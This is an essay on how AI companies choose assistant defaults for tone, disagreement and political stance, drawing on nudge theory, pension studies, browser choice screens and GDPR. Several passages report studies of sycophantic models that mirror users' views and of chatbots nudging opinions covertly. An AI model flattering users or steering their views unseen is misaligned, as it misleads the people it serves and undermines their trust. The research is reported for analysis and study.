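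Gemma took no position in any of its 900 responses, even when pressed for an answer. On this question, switching products would do more for a user than any amount of talking. Neither would help much on climate change and Nazism, where five of the six systems kept the same position for every user. All six did adapt to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on politics is not due to an inability to adapt.

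Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude because Claude is reticent about abortion also gets Claude's tone, answer length and readiness to disagree, and loses the memories ChatGPT had built up. The new default may also change. Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, but Grok 4.3 stopped accommodating liberals.

None of these studies measured how many people switch assistants because of how one behaves. The search-engine experiment suggests that few would switch just because they were offered the choice, and that more would after using the alternative for two weeks.

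### Knowing what to ask for

Users can only ask for a different answer if they know one is possible. Anyone can see that an answer is too long, but it is much harder to notice an objection that the assistant did not raise. Timoneda makes the same point about politics: a user who gets a balanced answer has no way of knowing that someone else got a partisan one.

Zhu and colleagues call the general problem an "agency paradox". Users can type any request into a chat box, yet they explore less than that freedom allows, perhaps because nothing on the screen shows them the alternatives. With a menu of four personalities, users can at least see those four options.

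The Claude conversations fit this pattern. Users specified a format in 30 percent of them but questioned the model's reasoning in only 15.8 percent and checked important facts in 8.7 percent. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or an app, users gave more instructions about format and were slightly less likely to question the reasoning. Anthropic notes that they may have checked the output elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

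Users' requests in chat probably do a good deal to override defaults for length and format, but much less to override defaults for how readily a system disagrees. A person who wants to quit a job can type "argue the other side" at any time, but has little reason to if the system's encouragement reads like an honest opinion of the plan.

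## The view that defaults should be chosen for users' good

Users who don't know that an assistant could object to their plans won't ask it to, so the company's default will stand. On this view, the company should choose the default that would do its users the most good and let them change it.

### The cafeteria argument

The argument predates chatbots. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagined the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. The food has to go in some order, and she could choose the one she thinks best for her customers, choose one at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. Few people would defend the last two options.

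Thaler and Sunstein call the first policy libertarian paternalism. It is paternalistic because the director tries to influence people's choices for their own good, and libertarian because anyone who wants the cake can still take it.

A longer companion article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), adds a fourth policy, which is to give customers what they would choose on their own. Opponents of paternalism usually favour this policy, but Sunstein and Thaler reply that it is often impossible to follow. If people take fruit when the fruit comes first and cake when the cake comes first, they have no settled preference for the director to respect. People do have settled preferences about some things. Most adults know which ice-cream flavours they like, and making asparagus the default flavour would only annoy them.

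The argument also assumes that people don't always choose well for themselves. As evidence, Thaler and Sunstein describe a study in which employees compared the retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled investment portfolios. One was their own, and the others matched the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

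### Why an assistant has no neutral setting

Like the director, an AI company cannot avoid choosing a default, because an assistant has to answer somehow. Refusing to take sides, answering briefly and mirroring the user are all stances that affect what the user comes away with, even if they can seem neutral.

Refusing to take a side seems right on abortion but wrong on whether the climate is warming, because it would suggest that the question is open. Somebody has to decide which questions get which treatment. *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of 2.49 million realistic requests for writing help on political issues, treats a consistent stance from a model as desirable on some issues but says it could look partisan on others, such as AI regulation.

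Balanced chatbots can also change users' minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that was balanced, always disagreed with them or always agreed with them. Of those who used the balanced chatbot, 31 percent changed their opinion, compared with 59 percent for the opposing one and 33 percent for the agreeable one. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and there was no group without a chatbot, so it is hard to know how many would have changed their minds anyway. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports that, on topics liberals tend to support, the model intended as a neutral control moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and a deliberately liberal model moved them no further.

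A model that answers briefly has to decide what to leave out. A three-sentence answer about quitting a job has room for some sympathy and a warning about savings, but perhaps not for health insurance as well, and the user can't see what the model dropped. But people may skim a long answer and miss the warning.

Mirroring users' views can give two people opposite answers to the same question and leave both more confident, even though it looks like the most deferential policy. Users also find it hard to recognise. The Transmitter reports that participants in experiments trusted sycophantic responses more and often called the models "objective" or "fair", even when the models were only repeating the participants' own views.

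*IssueBench* found that models also take consistent and often one-sided stances on issues that the prompts describe neutrally. Users could steer the models to any position on most issues, but stronger default stances were harder to overcome. All the models leaned the same way on the vast majority of issues, which limits what a user gains by switching products. However, the newer systems in Timoneda's study differed a good deal on abortion.

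### How far a built-in opinion moves users

Choosing an assistant's stance well matters much more if the stance affects what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

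Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good for society. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of them said it was good, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. An assistant critical of social media had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. Convenience explains some of the difference in the posts, since the assistant influenced the fastest writers most, but it also influenced those who spent four to six minutes writing. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

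The design exaggerates the effect of an ordinary default. The assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported its assigned side 86 percent of the time, and a company would be unlikely to release an assistant that lopsided. The survey also came only minutes after the writing.

The result has held up with more topics and more people. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues report two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with the biased assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

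*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from a much longer experiment, in which a chatbot argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, about a sixth of the shift that Jakesch and colleagues measured after a few minutes. One explanation the researchers offer is that a passing mention of basic income in an unrelated chat has less influence than a conversation about the policy. A built-in opinion probably matters most when someone is writing or thinking about that subject.

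A small shift can still affect many people when a company applies one default to everyone. If opinion is evenly split and follows a bell curve, moving everyone 0.034 standard deviations in the same direction would move about 1.4 percent of people from one side to the other, or 1.4 million out of a hundred million users. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the newer writing experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

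In all these persuasion experiments, the researchers gave the model its opinion. Two recent papers study writing help from models that nobody had told to take a side. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from one of three leading models. The study found that the help distorted readers' impressions of the writers' views. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had nine models draft or polish social media posts on contested topics and reports that they pushed the posts in particular directions. LinkedIn already offers this kind of polishing.

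### What follows from having to choose

Thaler and Sunstein show that the cafeteria director can't avoid influencing her customers. They then make the stronger claim that paternalism is unavoidable. But by their own definition, a policy is paternalistic only if its purpose is to make people better off. A director who puts the cake first because it has the highest profit margin influences her customers without being paternalistic. It remains open what she should aim for and how strongly she should influence their choices.

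An AI company has to give its assistant some tone, but the assistant doesn't have to offer an opinion on abortion. Memory has to start either on or off, but the company doesn't have to make the setting hard to find. The company can answer a complaint that a default exists by saying there had to be one, but that doesn't justify the particular default it picked.

Sunstein and Thaler partly accept this, since they rank policies by how hard they make it for a person to depart from what the planner prefers. Under the mildest policies, leaving the default takes almost no effort. A stricter planner adds procedural hurdles, such as the 21 days that American law gives older employees to consider waiving their right to sue for age discrimination. Beyond that, a planner may restrict the terms on which people can leave, or make leaving so burdensome that the policy is hardly libertarian. OpenAI's rule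 that a model should become less objective only when a user explicitly asks is a small procedural hurdle.

### Rules for choosing

Sunstein and Thaler would choose defaults by cost-benefit analysis where feasible, estimating how much people gain or lose under each one. The planner can't simply ask people what they would pay for each option, because the default affects their answers. When a full analysis is too difficult, Sunstein and Thaler suggest several simpler rules.

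A company could set its defaults to what most users would pick if they had to choose. Sunstein and Thaler think this is a sensible presumption, but it can be circular, since people may favour an option because it has been the default. For example, a survey of ChatGPT users would partly measure how used they are to ChatGPT.

Asking **what informed users would pick** accounts better for users' ignorance. Users probably need to try the alternatives to an assistant before they are informed, since trying Bing changed far more minds in the search-engine experiment than being offered it. A company could give randomly chosen users a blunter assistant for a month and then ask which they want, although those who prefer the blunter one may just have got used to it.

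Another rule is to **minimize opt-outs** by choosing the default that the fewest people reject. Suppose 10 percent of drivers opt out when the law presumes that they are organ donors, and 30 percent opt in when it presumes that they are not. Sunstein and Thaler would take this as a reason to presume donation, since more people are satisfied enough with that default to keep it. The rule appeals to companies because they already have the data, but those data don't distinguish users who are satisfied with a setting from users who have never noticed it.

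The company could also choose the default that does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong. Sunstein and Thaler reason similarly about pensions when they say that saving too little is usually worse for people than saving too much, though this isn't one of their three rules of thumb. Applied strictly, the rule compares defaults only by the worst mistake each could cause, regardless of how many people would suffer it.

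Finally, a company can ship no default and **prompt people to decide**. Thaler and Sunstein point out that this is a little paternalistic too, since many people would rather not choose.

### An example with two styles

These rules can lead to different defaults even in a simple case. Suppose an assistant can either encourage people (style A) or raise objections (style B). Seventy percent of users prefer A and lose 1 if they get B, because the objections are mildly annoying. The other 30 percent prefer B and lose 5 if they get A, perhaps because some of them quit jobs they should have kept. A tenth of the dissatisfied users switch and lose 0.2 each by doing so, while the rest keep the default.

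If the company ships A, 27 percent of users lose 5 and 3 percent pay to switch. If it ships B, 63 percent lose 1 and 7 percent pay to switch. The average losses are

- under default A: 0.27 × 5 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 1.356
- under default B: 0.63 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.644.

So B is the better default, even though most people prefer A. Hotels seem to reason similarly. Sunstein and Thaler observe that hotels cater to different tastes in smoking but not in mattresses, because the wrong mattress is a minor nuisance, while a smoky room is enough to drive guests away.

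| Rule | What the company ships | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| What most would pick | A | How many people prefer each style |
| What informed users would pick | A, unless trying B changes enough minds | What people prefer after using both |
| Fewest opt-outs | A (3% leave it, compared with 7% for B) | How many people leave each default |
| Least harm if wrong | B (the worst loss is 1, compared with 5 for A) | How much the worst-affected users lose |
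| Lowest average loss | B | Preferences, losses and switching rates |
| Prompt people to decide | Neither | What deciding really costs people |

The numbers are invented, and the result depends especially on how much the minority loses from getting A and how many of them switch. B remains the better default as long as the minority loses more than about 2.4 from getting A. The example also favors B by assuming that people who lose 5 are no more likely to switch than people who lose 1. If about 60 percent of the minority switched away from A, A would become the better default, because most of the people who badly wanted B would get it at a loss of only 0.2.

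People with more at stake are often more likely to change a default, as Roshan's employees were when the company matched their savings. But those employees knew what they stood to gain, while a user who needs an AI to raise objections may not know how much that would help them.

Choosing the default with fewer opt-outs gives the wrong answer in both versions of the example. When a tenth of the dissatisfied switch, fewer people leave A than B, so the rule favors A, though B is better. When 60 percent of the minority switch, 18 percent of all users leave A and 7 percent leave B, so the rule favors B, though A is now slightly better. The rule gives the right answer only when roughly a quarter to just under 60 percent of the minority would switch.

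### Why watching users does not settle it

A company has no direct measure of these losses, but it has records of what people do. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, explain why even excellent records would not fully measure the losses. In their model, a person compares how much they value each option, *u*(*x*), and behaves as if the act of leaving the default lowered their welfare by γ. They leave only if they value the best alternative more than the default by over γ. The act of leaving actually lowers their welfare by πγ, where π is between 0 and 1.

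Data on choices can reveal *u* and γ. It can't reveal π, because π has no effect on what anyone does. Its value depends on why people stay:

- If working out what to change takes real effort, and people judge that effort correctly, π is 1.
- If people stay out of habit, or never think about the setting, π is 0.
- If people procrastinate but foresee that they will, π equals β, the discount on the future that Blumenstock and colleagues measured.
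- If people procrastinate and always believe they will switch next week, they never pay the cost, and π is 0.

In the two-style example, nine tenths of the people who prefer B would rather lose 5 than switch, so the burden of switching appears to be at least 5 for them. The company would see the same behaviour whether the real burden was 0.2 or as large as it appears. If it is 0.2, requiring everyone to choose would produce an average loss of 0.2, much better than either default. If the whole apparent burden is real, requiring everyone to choose would produce an average loss of at least 0.27 × 5 + 0.63 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.0, worse than either default.

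Goldin and Reck prove that this holds generally in their model. Making people choose is the best policy available when π is low enough for everyone, and the worst when π is high enough. They applied the model to one firm's pension plan and found that the firm should make its employees choose if the real part of the cost is below 8 percent of the apparent cost, or about $160 for the median employee. If the real part is higher, the firm should set the default contribution rate that the fewest people leave.

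An earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015), was more reassuring. It compared several explanations of why people stay at a default and found that the best contribution rate was similar under most of them. Goldin and Reck think this is because the paper mainly compared one default with another. In the two-style example, B is likewise better than A whatever π is, because most of the loss under either default falls on people who never switch and so never make the effort of switching.

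A later paper gives a partial defence of counting opt-outs. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, show that when switching costs are small, a company should minimize a weighted count of the people who leave. For something continuous, such as a contribution rate or perhaps the length of an answer, each person's weight is

η × (1 − 1/(3β)),

where η is the person's switching cost relative to the average and 1/β is how much they exaggerate it. If people exaggerate the cost more than threefold, the weight is negative, and the company should choose a default that drives people to leave. For a short list of distinct options the weight is simply η, so this reversal can't happen. But these are results about costs close to zero, where almost everyone with a preference acts on it. They say little about a setting that most dissatisfied users never touch.

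Goldin and Reck also consider people who switch but choose badly. Someone might turn off the objections because encouragement is more pleasant, and then quit with no savings. If that is common, active users' choices are not a reliable guide to what is good for everyone else.

### Autonomy

Some critics would object even if a company always guessed right, because people are entitled to make their own mistakes. Sunstein and Thaler answer that people keep this right as long as they can opt out, and that it would be "fanatical" to let freedom of choice override every other consideration. In a 2004 critique, the economist Daniel Klein objected that their idea of freedom neglects coercion, which is traditionally libertarians' main concern. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell argued that a planner could aim to increase people's future liberty instead of their welfare. For an assistant, that might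 mean presenting more alternatives, even to someone who would be better off with firm advice.

The right to opt out protects people less than Sunstein and Thaler suggest. They rely on people to opt out of defaults that are bad for them, but defaults are effective because most people keep them. This may be acceptable in a cafeteria, where people can see the other food. It is harder to accept when an AI system's default leaves out an objection, because the user never sees what was left out. A company could address much of this problem by showing users how a different setting would change the answer they are reading, which would also make the company's own mistakes easier to correct.

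### Manipulation

Another complaint is that defaults bypass the judgement of people who aren't paying attention. But a default can work without being secret, as Roshan's openly random one did. A company can therefore publish its defaults and the reasons for them without making them ineffective.

Openness is less of a remedy for built-in opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the bias didn't protect them from it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Telling people that the model was biased against their party reduced its effect on their beliefs by only 28 percent. The chatbot was correcting errors, which is a good use of persuasion, but a warning might do just as little against a bad use. *Beyond the Monolithic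 Interface* (2026) cites evidence that people resist chatbots less than human sources because they think chatbots are less biased and less intent on persuading them.

A default opinion also undermines the right to opt out in a way that a default answer length does not. A user whom the assistant has persuaded has no reason to look for another setting, and the company would record that user as satisfied.

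### Self-interest

The cafeteria director in the example wants to help her customers, but a company also wants revenue. Sunstein and Thaler concede that planners are human and respond to improper pressures. They rely on competition and the right to opt out to constrain planners, but admit that a director has a lot of freedom when customers have no firm preferences.

Software companies have used default settings to promote AI. *Imposing AI* (2025), by Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, collects 90 examples from 53 apps and programs that originally worked without generative AI. The exercise-tracking app Strava added AI comments to people's activities without giving them a way to turn the comments off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and users could apparently stop it only for one video at a time. Notion, a program for notes and databases, put an AI summary field in every new database.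 Other apps let people decline an AI feature only with a phrase such as "maybe later".

Beignon and colleagues connect these defaults to the companies' need to show that people use AI and to justify higher prices. In January 2025, Microsoft announced price increases of 30 percent for family subscriptions to Microsoft 365 and 43 percent for personal ones. The examples came mostly from programs that the researchers and their contacts used, so they don't show how common the practice is. The researchers do not claim that the companies meant harm, but a designer trying to do users the most good would be unlikely to make a feature easy to start by accident and hard to remove.

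A default that serves the designer's interests need not look extreme. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell consider a designer that wants people to choose more of something than they would choose themselves. The designer does best by setting the default somewhat above the most popular level. It has little reason to go past the point where the number of people who want that much is falling fastest, because too many would opt out. A company that earned more from longer conversations could likewise ship an assistant that prolongs them slightly more than users want. Few people would bother to change the default, and the low number of opt-outs would look like evidence that users were content.

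Competition restrains some kinds of self-interest. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* notes that covert persuasion can drive users away once they detect it, and that independent auditors could discover a new political slant by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same prompts over time. Competition does not restrain flattery in the same way, because people in the experiments that The Transmitter describes were more likely to return to models that flattered them. A company that sets the default for its users' good may therefore have to release an assistant that some of them like less.

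## The view that users should be asked

On this view, a company should ask its users what they want, at least where they want different things. A company that instead picks a default for its users' good has to guess what they want, and it may be tempted to guess whatever earns it the most. If asked, the person thinking of quitting a job would have told the assistant, before the conversation began, how much disagreement they wanted.

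### Three designs

Under active choice, a new user might see two replies to the same question about quitting a job, one encouraging and one full of objections, and have to pick one before continuing. The company stores the choice, applies it to later chats, and lets the user change it in the settings.

A softer design asks people a few questions when they first open the product, such as how long and how blunt the answers should be, and lets them skip any question. Anyone who skips a question gets the company's chosen setting, so this design still has defaults. How much those defaults matter depends on how many people skip.

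An inferred default is a setting that the company guesses for one person. Legal scholars including Cass Sunstein, Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz have discussed tailoring defaults to individuals. If a user keeps typing "get to the point", the software could start giving shorter answers and display a line explaining the change, with a button to undo it. With the explanation and the button, the company is consulting the user rather than just guessing.

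### A pension form with no default

Some of the best evidence on active choice comes from a large American financial company that used it without meaning to. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes how the company gave new full-time employees 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join its 401(k). Employees who ignored the form stayed out of the plan, though the company did not publicize this. Only 5 percent ignored it, probably because it came in a packet with legally required forms and the human resources department sent reminders. In November 1997 the company switched to a telephone system and gave new employees a number to call if they wanted to join.

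Employees hired in the first seven months of 1997 had to return the form, and 69 percent of them had joined after three months. Among those hired in the same months of 1998, 41 percent had joined after three months. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The later group took thirty months to reach the participation rate that the earlier group reached in three.

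The form mostly got people to do early what they would have done eventually. It doesn't seem to have made them careless. Their average contribution rate was close to what employees without the form reached after thirty months, and people of similar age, pay and marital status differed less in their choices than they did without the form. The comparison wasn't randomized, and the company moved from paper to telephone when it dropped the form. But it also added loans and more investment funds to the plan, which should have made it more attractive to the later group, who had no form, so the form's effect may be larger than the comparison suggests.

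Carroll and colleagues also worked out when an employer should require a choice. In their model, the bother of changing a contribution rate varies over time, so it can be sensible to wait for a quiet month. Take someone who loses 0.3 for every month at the wrong rate, while the bother of changing it varies evenly between 0.25 and 1.75. A compulsory form costs this person 1 on average, because they can't choose the month. Without the form, the result depends on β, the weight they give to the future:

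- With a β of 1, they act in the first month when the bother is below about 1.2, and lose 0.90 on average.
- With a β of 0.5, they hold out for a month when it is below about 0.72, spend about two months at the wrong rate, and lose 1.14 on average.

The form helps the procrastinator and slightly harms the other person. People who would lose a great deal by keeping the default switch promptly without a form, and people who would lose almost nothing can keep it with little harm, so procrastination does the most damage to those in between. A required choice therefore works best when people procrastinate a lot and want very different things.

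The model assumes that employees know better than their employer what suits them. Carroll and colleagues think this is true of how much to save but not of how to invest, a decision in which employees often treat the company's default fund as advice. They would have the employer ask employees how much they want to save, but set a default for how the savings are invested. By the same reasoning, an AI company could ask people how long they like their answers, but it should be more hesitant to ask whether they would be better off with an assistant that disagrees with them.

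### Choice screens for browsers and search engines

In March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, began requiring phones to ask people which web browser they wanted. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, compared the use of Mozilla's Firefox browser in 27 EU countries and 43 others. Starting fifteen months after the rule took effect, Firefox had 113 percent more daily users on Apple's iOS in the EU than it would have had without the rule, but only 12 percent more on Android.

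The difference probably depends on how many people saw the question. Apple showed the screen to everyone who opened its Safari browser after updating their phone, and later showed it again, without a "Not Now" button, to people who still had Safari as their default. On Android, mainly people setting up a new or reset phone saw the screen. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33 to 68 percent among the Android users who saw it.

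These increases are for one browser and don't measure how far the whole market moved. The data came from Mozilla, which benefits from choice screens and employs two of the researchers. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that retention is five times higher when people choose Firefox on a choice screen, though many may have wanted Firefox already.

Asking users seems to help rival search engines less. In the American search experiment, asking led hardly any Google users to switch to Bing, while 14 percent of Bing users switched to Google. Allcott and colleagues predict that a choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's market share by just 1.3 percentage points.

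Results on organ donation are also mixed. In Johnson and Goldstein's imaginary scenario, people who had to choose agreed to be donors almost as often as those under opt-out. But Akesson and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth in which a yes-or-no question produced no more registrations than the usual opt-in form.

The design of the choice screen also affects which browser people choose. For *Can browser choice screens be effective?*, Akesson, Luca and colleagues (2023) had 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated phone or computer. Moving Chrome from first to fourth place on the list reduced its share by 7 percentage points, or about a tenth. Moving the device's preset browser from first to fourth reduced its share by 6 points, or 38 percent. When the screen appeared during set-up, 11 percent of people chose the preset browser, compared with 19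 percent when it appeared only after they had clicked on that browser.

Ninety-eight percent of participants preferred to see a choice screen, and the screens did not significantly lengthen set-up. Mozilla commissioned this study as well. People may have more patience for one question in an experiment than for the tenth on a new phone.

### When asking beats a default

In the two-style example, 70 percent of users lose 1 if they get an assistant that raises objections, and 30 percent lose 5 if they get one that encourages them. Suppose the product asks everyone which style they want, answering costs each person 0.2, and a fifth of people pick at random. Half of that fifth, or 10 percent of all users, end up with the wrong style, so the average loss is

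0.2 + 0.1 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5) = 0.42.

This is lower than the loss under either default (0.644 for objections and 1.356 for encouragement). If answering adds *c* to each person's loss and a share *r* of people pick at random, the average loss is *c* + 1.1*r*. With a fifth picking at random, the objecting default is better than asking once answering adds more than 0.424. If answering still adds 0.2, the objecting default is better once more than about 40 percent pick at random.

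Inattentive people may also take whatever is at the top of the list, as some of the browser choosers apparently did. The order then changes the result:

| How people answer | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Everyone picks the style that suits them | 0.20 |
| A fifth take the top option, and it is objections | 0.34 |
| A fifth pick at random | 0.42 |
| A fifth take the top option, and it is encouragement | 0.50 |
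| Everyone picks at random | 1.30 |

Even the last of these is slightly better than giving everyone encouragement. But the case for asking weakens if the people who need objections don't know it. Suppose a fifth of users still pick at random. If more than about 19 percent of the careful users who need objections choose encouragement by mistake, the company should ship the objecting style without asking.

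### What happens when people choose a chatbot's personality

Published trials of sign-up questions in AI assistants are hard to find. Some trials assign users a personality instead. In December 2025, the platform Agnes AI randomly gave 9,586 new users either a more or a less sociable persona, according to *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026). This design can measure how each persona affects users, but not which one they would have chosen.

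For *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot site called ChatLab and used its first tab to invite users to describe themselves and the character they wanted to talk to. Over seven to ten days, 22 people created 118 personas, between one and thirteen each, including a PhD supervisor, an ex-partner, a digital dog and the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Fourteen of the 22 had little or no experience with language models, so people evidently don't need to be experts to customize a chatbot.

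The participants, lonely adults in mainland China, did have a lot of encouragement, though. The researchers paid them, taught them to use the site, reminded them every day and urged them to be creative. Even so, four of them had a total of at least 90 exchanges with a chatbot they had not customized at all, including 38 of one participant's 46 exchanges. Some wanted more guidance, and one suggested a set-up like a new phone's, with one question per page.

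Preferences can also shift once people start talking. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, had 60 people set eight personality sliders, with labels such as "vibrancy" and "subservience", before each of three chats. They could move one slider after each exchange. In the chat about a stressful deadline, 63 percent kept experimenting with the settings, and in the one about a nightmare, the same share moved them back and forth. In the chat about leading a difficult team, 48 percent mostly kept their initial settings. The sliders stayed on the screen throughout, which must have made people more likely to use them.

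One answer at sign-up may not suit everything a person does. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) had 26 people try three versions of the same model. An energetic version earned the most trust for planning a trip, a neutral one for choosing a phone, and a methodical one for checking claims about a detox diet. Using the most trusted style for each task gave an average trust score of 5.70, compared with 5.18 for the best single style. That difference probably exaggerates the benefit, since only eight or nine people rated each combination of style and task, and most of them were young men who studied or worked in computing. Still, participants strongly favoured being able to choose a style or having the assistant adapt.

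ChatGPT now lets users choose some settings and infers other preferences. By January 2026, OpenAI (2026) was offering optional base styles such as Friendly, as well as controls for warmth and enthusiasm. ChatGPT's memory relies mostly on inference, since users explicitly request very few of its entries, and OpenAI's dots learn their owner's preferences over time. OpenAI has also introduced age prediction in most markets to identify users under 18.

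### What to ask, and when

Critics of this view worry that people will tire of the questions. In *From Prompting to Partnering*, Thu and Kocaballi (2025) tested a mock-up of ChatGPT that asked users questions to help them improve their requests. One of the six testers worried about "too many reflective-prompt questions", while another said the feature "takes a lot of thinking away".

Whether a question is worth asking depends on its subject. In the two-style example, one question reduces users' average loss by 0.22 compared with the better default. But if the wrong page layout causes a loss of only 0.1, a question about layout that adds a loss of 0.2 to answer can't be worthwhile, however well people answer it. A company should therefore ask only about behaviours where people's preferences differ and the wrong behaviour does real harm.

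No questionnaire could cover the thousands of other things an assistant does, from how it formats a recipe to when it mentions a doctor, so the company still has to choose good defaults for them. Asking can let users make a few of the most contested decisions themselves, much as Carroll and colleagues would ask employees how much to save but not which fund to invest in.

Someone who has never used a product is less likely to give a useful answer about it. Google users who had tried Bing for two weeks were much more likely to choose it than those who were simply asked, though most still went back to Google. Allcott and colleagues simulated making Bing the default in every browser and showing a choice screen later. This policy would cut Google's market share by 15 percentage points and, unlike making Bing the default without ever asking, leave consumers about as well off as before.

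Asking later can also backfire, since people in the simulated set-up were more likely to choose the preset browser when they had just clicked on it. If an assistant encourages people for a month and then asks what they prefer, many will probably choose what they are used to. The company could instead give new users a week of each style, in random order, before asking.

Random order would also address the advantage of being at the top of a menu. Neutral wording is harder to achieve. Few people would turn down a style called "Friendly", and most would likely set a slider labeled "subservience" low. Showing people how each style replies to the same message would help them judge the styles better than labels would.

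### Guessing instead of asking

When a company correctly guesses which setting a user wants, the user doesn't have to answer a question or search for the setting. Suppose that in the two-style example the company guesses each person's style, and a tenth of those who get the wrong one switch, at a loss of 0.2 each. If the guesses are equally accurate for both groups, the average loss is exactly twice the error rate. Guessing is then better than asking as long as the company is wrong about fewer than 21 percent of users. Above about 32 percent, giving everyone objections is better than guessing.

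But the company may be wrong more often about one group than the other. If it is right about everyone who prefers encouragement and wrong about half of those who need objections, it is wrong about only 15 percent of users, yet the average loss is 0.68, which is worse than under the objecting default. High overall accuracy can therefore hide a bad result for the people with the most at stake.

Stereotypes are likely to produce errors of this kind. A company that assumes from people's age or language that they want gentle treatment will be wrong about everyone in the group who wants the opposite. Personality is not a very reliable guide either. Abukar and colleagues found that more extraverted people tended to trust the energetic assistant more, but people with similar personality scores didn't always prefer the same one. Carroll and colleagues note that employers rarely tailor pension defaults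 to individual employees, partly because they worry about the legal consequences of treating them unequally.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports that data from many people can identify the dimensions on which preferences vary, such as how much detail an answer should have, but can't fully determine what a particular user wants on each one. A company could use such data to decide which questions to ask and let each user answer them.

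More accurate guesses also require more data. Some of Zheng and colleagues' participants were surprisingly willing to provide it, and imagined letting a chatbot see their social media activity, search history or menstrual cycle. Others wanted limits, such as a button to control when it could use their location, or a way to block certain memories and restore them later. Thu and Kocaballi's interviewees liked the idea of a stored profile where they could enter their profession, skill level or dietary restrictions. Such a profile needs no surveillance, and users already know what is in it.

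Users can't correct a guess they don't know about. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT's list of memories may not realize that the assistant has recorded their political views or a health problem. Guesses based on what people respond well to may also make an assistant too agreeable. In the experiment with students' chat histories, a memory profile made several models more likely to agree too readily with the user, which few people would have chosen if asked.

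For some settings, though, guessing may be more reliable than asking the user. A fifteen-year-old who wants the adult version of a chatbot has a reason to lie about their age, so a company can't rely on asking. Age prediction avoids that problem, but it will sometimes treat an adult as a child or a child as an adult, and the company has to decide which mistake it would rather make.

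## The view that law should set protective defaults

A company can earn more from a default that harms its users than from one that helps them. Supporters of this view argue that companies won't correct such a default out of goodwill, and that letting users change it in a settings menu won't solve the problem. They conclude that legislators should set a default that protects people and leave users free to relax it.

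In the two-style example, suppose the company earns 1 more from every user who gets the encouraging style, because those users chat for longer. If encouragement is the default, 97 percent of users get that style, compared with 7 percent if objections are the default. The company therefore has an incentive to make encouragement the default, which earns it an extra 0.90 per user but leaves the average user 0.71 worse off, even though users have the same options either way. A conscientious company could give up the money, but its competitors could carry on as before, whereas a law would apply to all of them.

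Offering people a protection often does little if they have to sign up for it. From 2013, British banks had to offer customers text alerts about their overdrafts, but only 3 to 8 percent signed up. Yet the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2016 that half of the people who had recently used an overdraft did not know they had.

### Data protection by default

The broadest legal rule on defaults is Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018 (text reproduced in ISW Legal's *Chapter 4 · Controller and Processor*). By default, a "controller", the organization that decides why and how to process personal data, may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it. The European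 Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explains in a summary for businesses that processing should increase only if the user intervenes.

Article 25(2) of the GDPR lets a company's default settings use personal data that is necessary for the purpose the company states, so it doesn't require every setting to be off by default. Answering a question about quitting a job requires little data, but a company that advertises "an assistant that knows you" could argue that it needs months of old chats. The article also covers only personal data, so it doesn't address an assistant that flatters every user without using data about them.

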